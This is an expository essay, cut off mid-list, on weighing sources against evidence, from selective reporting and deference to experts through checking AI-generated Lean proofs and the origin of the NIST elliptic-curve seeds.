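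Yudkowsky's other example is a "clever arguer" hired by the owner of a box to persuade a buyer that it contains a diamond. The arguer is not allowed to lie, but he can leave things out. In a companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky contrasts him with a curious inquirer who examines the boxes before writing down a conclusion. The inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the diamond because it depends on the signs on the boxes, whereas the arguer's is evidence only of which owner paid him more. The true facts the arguer mentions still count as evidence, which raises the question of how much weight to give them.

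In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's belief should start at 50% and rise with each good point, since each one shows that the arguer had not yet run out. It should drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows that he had nothing more. Another commenter added that the drop can start earlier, because people usually lead with their best material and a poor first point suggests that the rest will be worse.

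This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can dismiss an unwelcome argument by saying that the speaker selected it. Yudkowsky warns against doing so. Someone who has followed a dispute for years probably knows her own side's best arguments already, so an opponent's one-sided speech gives her no reason to imagine further arguments in her favor, and she has to face the facts in the speech. A listener should worry most about selection when the subject is new to her and she has heard from only one side. Hiring an arguer for each side nearly solves the problem when there are only two boxes, but Yudkowsky doubts that this works for questions with many sides.

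### When the source cannot gain by hiding anything

Under some conditions, a receiver can overcome a source's selection of evidence without trusting the source. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can withhold information about his product from buyers who assume that anything he withholds is unfavorable. Suppose that products are spread equally across ten grades of quality, from 1 to 10, and that each seller can prove his grade at no cost but can't fake it. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay for an average product, grade 5.5. Sellers of grades 6 to 10 would then do better by proving their grade. That leaves grades 1 to 5 among the silent, with an average of 3, so grades 4 and 5 prove theirs too. Grade 3 follows, then grade 2, until only grade 1 sellers have any reason to stay quiet, and buyers can treat silence as a sign of grade 1. Economists call this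 process unravelling, and through it buyers learn every seller's quality, regardless of which sellers are honest.

The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. If half of all sellers have never had their product graded and can't prove that they haven't, silence may be innocent. By the same reasoning as before, sellers with grades 5 and above still prove their grade, but those with grades 1 to 4 stay silent like the ungraded sellers, and buyers pay all silent sellers the price of a product of about grade 4.6. A seller's reputation for candor then matters again, because buyers want to know which silent sellers are hiding a grade.

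*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The customer can check the chart's arithmetic, but she is much less likely to know whether the salesman has other charts, perhaps of breakdowns or repair bills, so she can't tell what to make of their absence. The reader of the supplement study is in the same position, because she doesn't know that there were 19 other tests.

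Preregistration fixes this by showing which results are missing. Before they see the data, researchers file a public, dated plan that lists the tests they will run and identifies the one that will decide the question. A reader who finds 20 tests in the plan and one in the paper can ask about the other 19, or treat them as failures. If the company publishes all 20, she can hold each test to a stricter threshold of 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false positive back down to about 5%.

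A registered plan guards against selective reporting only if it is specific and was written before the data were collected, and if the reader compares it with the paper. The register must also be complete. A company that runs 20 unregistered pilot studies and registers a repeat of the luckiest one has not gained much, since the repeat is a fresh test and will probably fail. But a company that registers 20 separate trials and advertises one has still selected its evidence, and a reader who looks up only the advertised trial will miss this. When these conditions hold, the reader no longer has to rely on the company's honesty to rule out selection, but still has to rely on it to trust that the measurements are real.

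### How people weigh sources against evidence

Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to test how people actually reason. In the first, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short conversations in which one person tried to convince another of something. In one conversation, Dave says that a drug is safe because he has read that it had no side effects. The versions differed in whether he had read about one experiment or fifty, and in whether he had read this in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Both the source and the amount of evidence clearly affected the ratings, and the source had the larger effect. Strong evidence from a good source also earned higher ratings than the two separate effects would predict.

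The students were broadly right to combine the two this way. Dave's listener has seen no experiments and knows only that an email mentions fifty, so the levelling out applies. Anyone who could invent one experiment in an email could as easily invent fifty. The interaction is only a modest test of Bayesian reasoning, though, because it shows the general pattern but not whether the students weighted each factor correctly.

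The second experiment measured changes in people's own beliefs. Hahn and colleagues asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates whether an invented energy drink called FIZZ would give them more energy, before and after reading a recommendation from either a consumer watchdog or the same spam sender. The strongest recommendation cited glucose content and independent tests in which athletes ran 6% faster over 200 metres. A weaker one quoted a football team and a tennis player, and a very weak one praised the bubbles and the name. The source made a significant difference only for the version with celebrity quotations, which changed beliefs more when it came from the watchdog.

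This looks like outweighing, but with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students also had no way to check the figures. A spammer can invent a 6% improvement as easily as a tennis player's praise, so a careful reader should have kept the source in mind. If the spammer's statistics did persuade the students as well as the watchdog's, the students were treating evidence that looked checkable as if someone had checked it.

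Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether surprising claims lower trust in the people who make them. They asked 131 people to rate the reliability of sources such as Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Participants then read a claim from him and rated him again. Some read that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink, and others that it is valium. On a scale from 0 to 10, expected claims raised ratings by an average of 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. A repeat with 79 people found a similar rise of 0.51 but a fall of only 0.2, too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

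A third test, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants saw a source make an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a different, neutral claim from the same source. Their ratings were 0.64 points lower after an unexpected claim. People seem to judge sources by their claims even when they aren't prompted to, though the effect of surprise alone is less well established than the effect of fulfilled expectations in the direct ratings.

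In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a claim from a worthless source should leave belief unchanged. In the same experiments, however, participants' belief in a claim fell when they learned that it came from an unreliable source, by 0.72 points in one sample and 1.73 in another. That would be reasonable if such sources were wrong more often than chance, as in Olsson's model. But it is hard to see why that would be true of a five-year-old with a toy weather station, one of the unreliable sources in the 2015 version of the study. The child might get Stockholm's temperature wrong but has no reason to avoid the right answer.

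Under Bayes' rule, a receiver should trust someone less after an implausible claim, as the fall from 80% to 44% showed. But this works well only if the receiver's own starting beliefs are sensible. Collins and colleagues point out that if two political camps each treat the other's claims as signs of unreliability, they will drift further apart, and faster still if each takes the other's word as evidence for the opposite. A receiver who can check a surprising claim should therefore do so before lowering their trust in the source. Collins and colleagues accept that the source isn't obviously relevant when an argument is deductively valid or the receiver can check all the relevant facts, but they place most real arguments between that case and total reliance on someone else.

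### One manuscript under two names

Peer reviewers fall in that middle ground. They have the whole manuscript and the expertise to judge it, but rarely the time to redo the work. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by two economists at Chapman University. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. A journal editor sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither.

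The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, because the name could not have affected who agreed to take part. In this group, 65% of those who saw Inoua's name on the manuscript recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. About 10% of those who saw Inoua's name wanted to accept the manuscript outright or after minor changes, compared with 59% of those who saw Smith's.

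Some influence from reputation is defensible. A reviewer who can't rerun an analysis has reason to think that an eminent economist is less likely to have botched it. Reputation is also a fair guide to what is worth reading. Among those who replied to the invitation to review, 39% accepted when it named Smith and 31% when it was anonymous. But the reviewers also rated whether the data supported the conclusions, and those ratings were higher when Smith's name was on the paper. A reader who has worked through the data, whether a person or an AI model, can answer that question without knowing who collected them, because a statistic's validity doesn't depend on who signs the paper.

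The experiment can't show how far the reviewers went wrong, because nobody knows what verdict the manuscript deserved. They may have read it carefully and given the name too much weight. Or their reading may have been closer to the weak check than to the strong one, in which case Bayes' rule would produce roughly the same large gap between a laureate and a novice. The experiment also used only one paper and an extreme case, a Nobel laureate. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts and found only weak signs that the prestige of the author's country or university affected the ratings.

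Even a perfectly calibrated reviewer would have a reason to leave the author's name out of the verdict. An editor who knows that Smith wrote the paper can allow for his record herself, and she asks for reports to learn what the manuscript adds to that record. If three reviewers each raise their verdicts because of Smith's name and she then considers it too, she counts his reputation four times.

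## The view that an authority's judgment should replace one's own assessment

If reports already reflect Vernon Smith's reputation, an editor who also weighs that reputation counts it several times. Someone who weighs an expert's verdict alongside her own reasons risks a similar mistake, because the expert has probably considered those reasons already. Defenders of preemption conclude that once she finds someone who judges a subject better than she does, she should adopt that person's verdict and stop relying on her own reasons.

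The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wanted to know what could justify obeying a political authority. Keren quotes his 1986 answer in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. The normal way to show that an official has authority over a citizen is to show that the citizen will probably comply better with the reasons he already has by following the official's directives than by working from those reasons himself. Raz similarly argued that a person trading shares who treats a better-informed adviser's word as one consideration among several will sometimes overrule it and do worse as a result.

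Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends this to belief. The receiver may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out herself. It is also enough if the resulting belief is more likely to survive her later reflection. The authority need not be a person, and Zagzebski counts satellite navigation as an example. In her book *Epistemic Authority*, she adds that the receiver's reason to defer doesn't depend on what the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the receiver would have had reason to believe that instead.

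Keren points out that a command can create a new reason to act, as an order to drive on the left does, but an expert's word can only pass on good reasons for belief that she already has. If she has none, her word misleads. Keren still accepts preemption, because he thinks that all trust involves giving up some precautions. Parents who install cameras throughout the house, for example, don't trust the babysitter. He may be right about what trust involves, but that doesn't settle whether trusting is the best way to get true beliefs.

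### The track-record argument in numbers

Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, her adviser is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree on about 320. The adviser will be right on 285 of these and she will be right on 35. Her score depends on what she does when they disagree:

| When they disagree, she overrules the adviser | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
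|---|---|
| Never | 950 |
| A quarter of the time, at random | 888 |
| When she feels sure | 921 |
| When her answer passes a partial check | 953 |
| When her answer passes a completed check | 984 |
| Always | 700 |

Overruling the adviser at random lowers her accuracy because she replaces about eight right answers with wrong ones for each wrong answer she corrects. This holds even if their errors aren't independent. If she were right on all 50 questions that the adviser got wrong, she would still be wrong on 300 that the adviser got right.

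She gains by overruling the adviser only if she has a signal that is more than about eight times as likely to appear when she is right and the adviser is wrong as when the reverse is true. Feeling sure is seldom that informative. In the table, she feels sure in 80% of the disagreements where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong, a likelihood ratio of only 4. A partial check like casting out nines has a ratio of 9, which is just enough. The completed check passes 99% of true answers and 0.1% of false ones, so she corrects nearly all of the 35 mistakes and introduces almost none. Raz's argument therefore works for people who can't tell when they are right, and a good check lets them tell.

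Keren objects that an investor must either sell or not sell, while a believer can also suspend judgment, so a believer might do best to suspend judgment whenever she and the expert disagree. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that the believer should follow the authority in doing so. Zagzebski grants that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about having true ones may suspend judgment more often. In the example, suspending judgment on every disagreement gives up 285 true beliefs to avoid 35 false ones, which is worth it only if a false belief is more than eight times as bad as a true one is good.

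### How a verdict could cancel one's own reasons

The track-record argument shows that deferring can help, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the layperson's reasons. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that the authority's verdict undercuts those reasons, which is different from providing ordinary counterevidence. If a man sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them, he has no evidence that they are some other color. But he can no longer use their appearance to judge their color, and looking longer won't help.

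In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann applies this view to a pupil named Sara, who has always assumed that any two events either happen at the same time or don't. She then learns that Einstein rejected this assumption. Einstein presumably had all the everyday experience she has, and he was far better at working out what it implied. If she adds her experience to his verdict, she will end up at least slightly less confident than he was. She will then depart from what she has reason to think is the best reading of all the evidence, including her own. Grundmann concludes that she shouldn't use her experience at all.

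This argument applies only if Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacked, that he relied on considerations from outside physics, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Someone who has run a test the expert hasn't seen doesn't meet the first condition, so she may use the result even on this account.

Grundmann also defines expertise by both method and subject. As in Goldman's eclipse example, an astronomer is better than a layperson at predicting a comet's return but no better at seeing that it has arrived. Similarly, a layperson who has completed a check may know far less than the expert about the subject and still be just as able to tell whether the claim she checked is true.

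### Four thousand pills an hour

Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whom Grundmann quotes, objects that preemption leaves the patient with no grounds for refusing, because the doctor's word has replaced whatever he knew about pills. Lackey prefers to treat experts as weighty advisers whose opinions a person combines with everything else she knows. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks this fails, because the patient would be relying on reasons that no longer count once the doctor has given a verdict. In the same way, a man who has been told that a red lamp is shining on some widgets can't use their red appearance to show that there is no lamp.

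Grundmann's own solution is to let the verdict cancel only reasons that belong to the expert's field. The patient would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them, so he can infer that other doctors disagree with his. He can also use logic and knowledge from other fields. But Grundmann accepts that a patient in an isolated community, who knew nothing about other doctors, might have to believe the advice. (Given the stakes, he might still want a second opinion before acting on it.)

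The model of a source that may be guessing handles this case without a special rule. Suppose the patient starts out 99% sure that the doctor is reliable and thinks the advice has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. Suppose also that an unreliable doctor would give this advice once in a thousand consultations. Once the patient hears it, the probability that the doctor is reliable drops to about one in ten thousand, and the probability that the advice is right rises to about the same figure. This result depends on the patient's low opinion of the advice, which draws on the kind of medical reasons he would have to ignore under preemption.

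Lackey's approach is risky when the receiver's impressions are wrong. Grundmann gives the example of a rope that fits tightly round the equator and is then made 12 metres longer. Most people guess that the rope would be almost no distance from the ground, but it would be about 1.9 metres away on average. Someone who was certain of her guess would take an expert's correct answer as proof that the expert was incompetent. Yet anyone who remembers that a circle's circumference is 2π times its radius can divide 12 by 2π and get the answer without relying on her first impression or the expert.

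### When the layperson already agrees

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger argues that preemption gives especially bad results when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. A student who has proved a theorem and then hears her professor confirm it would have to base her belief on the professor's word instead of her own proof.

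The philosopher Katherine Dormandy argues that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's judgment leaves a belief with less support than it could have. In her example, a botanist on an Alpine hike says that some purple flowers are Bavarian gentians. A hiker who had already read this can keep her belief if the botanist turns out to be a fraud, but only if she hasn't let his word replace her reading. Dormandy would let an authority's judgment cancel the reasons against it, but not the reasons for it. Raz similarly held that commands displace only the reasons for disobeying.

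Grundmann replies that a layperson who reaches the right answer may have done so by luck, so it is safer to rely on the expert even when the two agree. That is a good reason to give the botanist more weight, but not to discard the book. If the botanist learned the flower's name from the same book, counting both would count the same evidence twice. But the book would still matter if the botanist later lost his credibility, much as Bob's letter did when Muñoz imagined losing faith in Alice.

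### Do judgments screen evidence?

In Yudkowsky's diagram, a known argument screens off the expert's belief, while under preemption the expert's belief screens off the argument. Weatherson's *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009) examines a general principle of the second kind. A rational person judges that a claim is true on the basis of some evidence, E. Let J be the fact that she has made this judgment. J looks like evidence, because someone else who learned of it would have a reason to believe the claim. But she based her judgment on E, so she seems to be double counting if she uses both. She can avoid this by letting E screen off J, or by letting J screen off E, so that once she has made up her mind, only J counts.

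Weatherson uses an analogy with a detective to support the idea that evidence may become redundant once it has led to a judgment. Fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there, the fingerprints add nothing. Perhaps evidence in general matters only because it leads to judgments.

Weatherson thinks this principle underlies the popular view that people who are equally good at judging a question should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. He adapts a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends always split the restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. They are equally good at mental arithmetic, but one evening one gets $42 each and the other gets $45. On Christensen's view, each should become about equally confident in the two answers. That makes sense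 if their only evidence is that two reliable people disagree. But suppose the bill was $70. Each friend's half is $35, the tip on that is $7, and the total is $42. The friend who worked this out has as evidence both her belief that the answer is $42 and a calculation that proves it.

Weatherson's first objection to the principle involves a doctor named Helen, who has been on duty for 12 hours and knows that doctors are usually too cautious by then. She thinks a drug is probably right for her patient but wants tests to make sure it won't harm him. If her judgment had replaced the medical evidence, she should correct for her probable overcaution and prescribe the drug immediately. Weatherson considers this terrible medical practice, because she still has evidence that the drug might harm him. The example isn't decisive, though, because Helen could accept that she was probably being too cautious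 and still order the tests, given how much harm a mistake would do.

The regress argument is stronger. If J replaces E, J becomes her evidence, and she can form a second judgment, J′, about what J supports. By the same principle, J′ replaces J, a third judgment replaces J′, and so on, until she has no evidence left.

One reply is that the regress is harmless, because a rational person makes only judgments she would still endorse after learning she had made them. Weatherson responds with the example of a baseball fan who knows he is slightly overconfident. Whenever he gives a team a probability x of winning, the correct figure is x + sin(2πx)/50. If he says 75%, he should have said 73%. But now 73% is his judgment, and the same correction lowers it to 71%. Repeating the correction takes him down to 50%, even for a game in which he knows one team is much stronger. Only 0%, 50% and 100% need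 no correction, and none of them is sensible for such a game.

The other response is to stop the regress at J and say that later judgments don't replace it. Weatherson sees no reason to stop there instead of at the evidence itself. Suppose everyone knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. Someone who concludes that it contains four pieces of fruit has evidence that obviously entails this, even if a friend says there are five.

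The regress shows that judgments don't always screen evidence, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do. It also concerns a person's view of her own evidence, whereas preemption concerns a layperson and an expert. But the layperson can't defer about everything, because she has to judge for herself who the expert is and what the expert said. Zagzebski also bases authority on the judgment of the person who defers to it.

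### Keeping the evidence in play

If an authority's judgment doesn't replace the evidence, the receiver still has to decide how much weight to give that judgment. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly defends the Total Evidence View, which holds that a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what other people have concluded from it. He argues that giving equal weight to opinions alone makes it too easy for a belief to count as reasonable. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports only 30% confidence in a hypothesis. Both misread it, and one arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. If they settle on 80%, they follow the equal-weight rule perfectly, even though the only evidence they can offer each other counts against the hypothesis.

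Kelly also thinks it is a mistake to ignore disagreement. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof of an important conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one by one. Each independently says it is unsound. Although they are wrong, Kelly thinks she should become less confident, because she can't be certain that she has reasoned correctly even when she has. A genuine proof is strong evidence and can outweigh one colleague's mistaken opinion, but enough independent opinions will outweigh the proof. Grundmann argues in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* that the Total Evidence View and the equal-weight rule both give the wrong answer in some cases, and he defends a form of preemption for disagreements between equals too.

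### Following only part of an argument

Most people who read a technical argument can follow some steps and not others. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that scientists are often in this position too. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone, so each had to rely on work they couldn't fully assess. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, and that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it.

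Checking part of an argument reduces this dependence without ending it. Suppose an argument has ten steps, all of which must be right, and each step has a 99% chance of being right if it comes from an expert and 80% if it comes from a stranger. The whole argument then has a 90% chance of being sound if it is the expert's and 11% if it is the stranger's. If a reader confirms eight steps and can't follow the other two, the figures rise to 98% and 64%. (The stranger's should rise a little further, because eight correct steps suggest that he is better than she thought.) Reputation still makes a large difference, but only because of the two steps she couldn't check. If those are also the hardest steps, they are where even an expert is most likely to have made a mistake.

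When experts disagree about steps like these, Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence for a novice to use: how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. He warns that counting the experts who agree can mislead, because a disciple who would repeat anything his guru said would agree whether the claim was true or false, and so adds no support. If one expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, three independent endorsements multiply them by 64, but a guru and two such disciples multiply them by only 4.

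The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a more personal case for deference in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right, then finding the rebuttals just as obviously right, and then being convinced again by the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what the archaeologists said. He reasons in Bayesian terms that if false arguments in a field convince him as often as true ones do, his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change his mind. He also thinks society needs some people who take strange arguments seriously, because otherwise nobody would discover that a basic assumption was wrong.

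### A convincing reading and a completed check

How much Kelly's mathematician should defer to her colleagues depends on whether she has only read through her proof or has completed a check of it. Suppose she starts with even odds that the proof is sound, and that a careful reading passes every sound proof but also one unsound proof in twenty. After the reading, her odds are 20 to 1, or 95%. If her colleagues reject 90% of unsound proofs and 10% of sound ones, each independent rejection divides her odds by nine. One rejection lowers her confidence to 69%, two to 20%, and four to about 0.3%. If she had instead used a check that passes only one unsound proof in a million, she would still be more than 99% confident after four rejections.

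Seven rejections would lower even that figure to about 17%, so Kelly is right that enough independent opinions can outweigh any evidence short of certainty. But seven colleagues would be very unlikely to make the same mistake independently. A shared cause, such as an ambiguous definition, would be much more likely. She can also ask each of them which step fails, and then check that step.

The case for deferring therefore applies to the mathematician who has only read her proof, and to anyone else whose confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right. Raz's investor, Einstein's pupil and Velikovsky's reader all lack a reliable way to tell their good judgments from their bad ones. A completed check gives them one if its error rate comes from testing it on cases with known answers, not from how convincing the result feels. Weatherson's and Kelly's arguments for keeping the evidence apply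 to a reading as well as to a check, but they don't make a weak reading strong enough to overrule an expert. In the restaurant, neither friend needs to defer or settle for even odds between $42 and $45, because either can multiply 35 by 1.2 on a phone.

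## What a completed check settles and what it leaves to trust

Once the friends in the restaurant have multiplied 35 by 1.2, they only have to trust the phone, but checks on harder claims leave more to trust. In late 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced discoveries with very different amounts of checkable evidence. Some of OpenAI's mathematics papers came with machine-checked proofs, and anyone with a computer could confirm Anthropic's answer to an old puzzle in cryptography. But when the two companies jointly warned of weaknesses in internet encryption, they published no evidence.

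### One author, 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal AI model made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

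Many of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that around 45% of the papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. Another published figure, 42%, is lower because it counts main results instead of papers, so it leaves out papers whose code proves only an intermediate result. The post also lists 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. If the other 252 all belong to different papers, the code states the main theorem for about 35% of the papers in the release.

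OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of its papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because a single error caused all three withdrawals. 55% of the papers lacked code, so the error had about a 55% chance of falling in that group even if Lean made no difference. The way Lean works is a much better reason to trust the papers it has checked.

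### What Lean's kernel verifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People who write proofs in Lean rarely spell out every step. They use tactics, small programs that search for the steps, and Lean assembles the results into a complete proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows by the rules of Lean's logic.

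If a tactic has a bug or an AI model guesses badly, the kernel rejects the result. So a reader doesn't have to trust whatever produced the answer, as with Mehlhorn's certifying program. The proof is transferable in Easwaran's sense, except that a machine checks it instead of an expert reader.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" that formal proof removes. No mathematician can check every result her work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can build on a stranger's theorem. Once the kernel has accepted a proof from OpenAI, the company's reputation and the number of failed attempts it discarded have no bearing on whether the theorem is true. Its reputation can still help a reader decide where to start. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean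 will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but can't detect that the result is uninteresting.

The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. Xena links to an August 2026 postmortem of a soundness bug in the kernel, the kind of bug that can let through a proof of something false. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that users can export proofs and check them independently. A false theorem would then have to get past two programs, which is unlikely unless both contain the same mistake.

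Lean also can't show that its own foundations are consistent. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner, who showed how to translate mathematics from set theory, the usual foundation, into a logic like Lean's and back. Translating back requires extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Lean won't reassure someone who doubts set theory, but neither would an ordinary published proof.

### What a reader still has to inspect

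The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a block of Lean code isn't enough to show that a theorem has been proved. The project must compile without errors, and the build must include the file that contains the main theorem. If the build leaves that file out, the project can compile even though Lean never checks the main proof.

A reader should then find out which axioms the proof uses. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, but authors can add their own. Someone who added 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom could prove it in one line, and then use it to prove any other statement.

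Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which lets them outline an argument first and fill it in later. Lean gives a warning but accepts everything built on the gap. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, which examined an earlier OpenAI release, found no "sorry" in the ten main files and no added axioms.

Some proofs use a tactic called native_decide, which settles a statement by compiling a program and running it. This is much faster than having the kernel check every step, so it would suit a job like checking Houston's 872-symbol list. But Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the reader must then also trust the compiler, the software that runs the compiled program, and any outside code linked to it.

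A reader can find all three without reading the proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and both "sorry" and native_decide show up in the list as extra axioms.

Such a list doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because they produce what noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target". In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative, although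 in ordinary arithmetic 3 − 5 is −2.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a short formal statement with the paper by eye. But some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's library of human-checked mathematics.

The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose paper proof no single person has followed in full. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left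 a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. But a mistake that made the list too broad could have gone unnoticed.

### Tools that shorten the inspection

SafeVerify takes two files, one with the statement to be proved and one with the submitted proof. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it runs the contents of both files through the kernel again. This catches code that adds a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel's approval. SafeVerify then compares the two files, so a proof of an easier statement fails. It doesn't recheck imported libraries unless the user modifies the script.

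Comparator works similarly. Someone writes a challenge file that states the theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the tool confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that theorem using only approved axioms. OpenAI's releases include such files, so a search of the code for "sorry" will find intentional gaps.

With either tool, the reader can concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses. She still relies on the kernel, the tool and her own computer, but none of these came from the proof's author.

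The remaining requirement is mostly computing power. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor. In 2026 Anthropic generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Xena post reports that its author's machine quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

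He also ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, because building a Lean project can execute any code its author put in it. A reader without a sandbox would need some trust in the author before running the check.

Xena adds that for many of OpenAI's October papers, nobody has yet worked through all of these tests, although its author has no reason to believe that any would fail. Until someone does, the evidence in those papers can be checked, but the check is not complete.

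### The papers without a formal proof

The reputation of OpenAI's model still matters for the papers without a formal proof. These are probably a little worse on average than the formally proved ones, because an error in a paper would prevent anyone from formalising it correctly. A reader who uses the formal proofs as a track record, since the same model wrote all the papers, should allow for this difference. For example, if 2% of the 722 papers contain a serious error, and all of those roughly 14 papers are among the 470 whose main theorem has no Lean code, the error rate is about 3% in that group and zero in the other.

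A paper without a formal proof may still be correct, though, just as some of the sellers gave no grade because their products had never been graded. A model may have been unable to formalise the paper because Lean's libraries lack many of the definitions that recent mathematics needs, or the formal proof may have been unfinished on 6 October. A specialist who wants to rely on one of these papers still has to read it, as the checkers of the 4chan proof did.

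### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Anthropic's discovery concerned a set of curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000 for use in cryptography. Each of the main ones has the form:

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

Here p is a large prime, and "mod p" means only remainders after division by p count. The system's security depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, impractical in the other. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that nearly all values of b should be safe, but someone might be able to engineer a weak one.

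To make this harder, the standard derives b by putting a number called a seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, so a designer can't choose b directly. She could still try one seed after another until the hash gave her a curve that only she knew how to break. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and it had a bad reputation in this field because it had planted a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

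The best testimony about the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee credited with generating them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his recollection that he had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. In October 2026, a team at Anthropic claimed the bounty after finding that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

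Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure:

1. Take the time in seconds since the start of 1970 and use it to start drand48, a standard random number generator.
2. Produce 20 bytes, one at a time, and treat them as a seed.
3. If the seed gives an unsuitable curve, reject it and produce the next 20 bytes.

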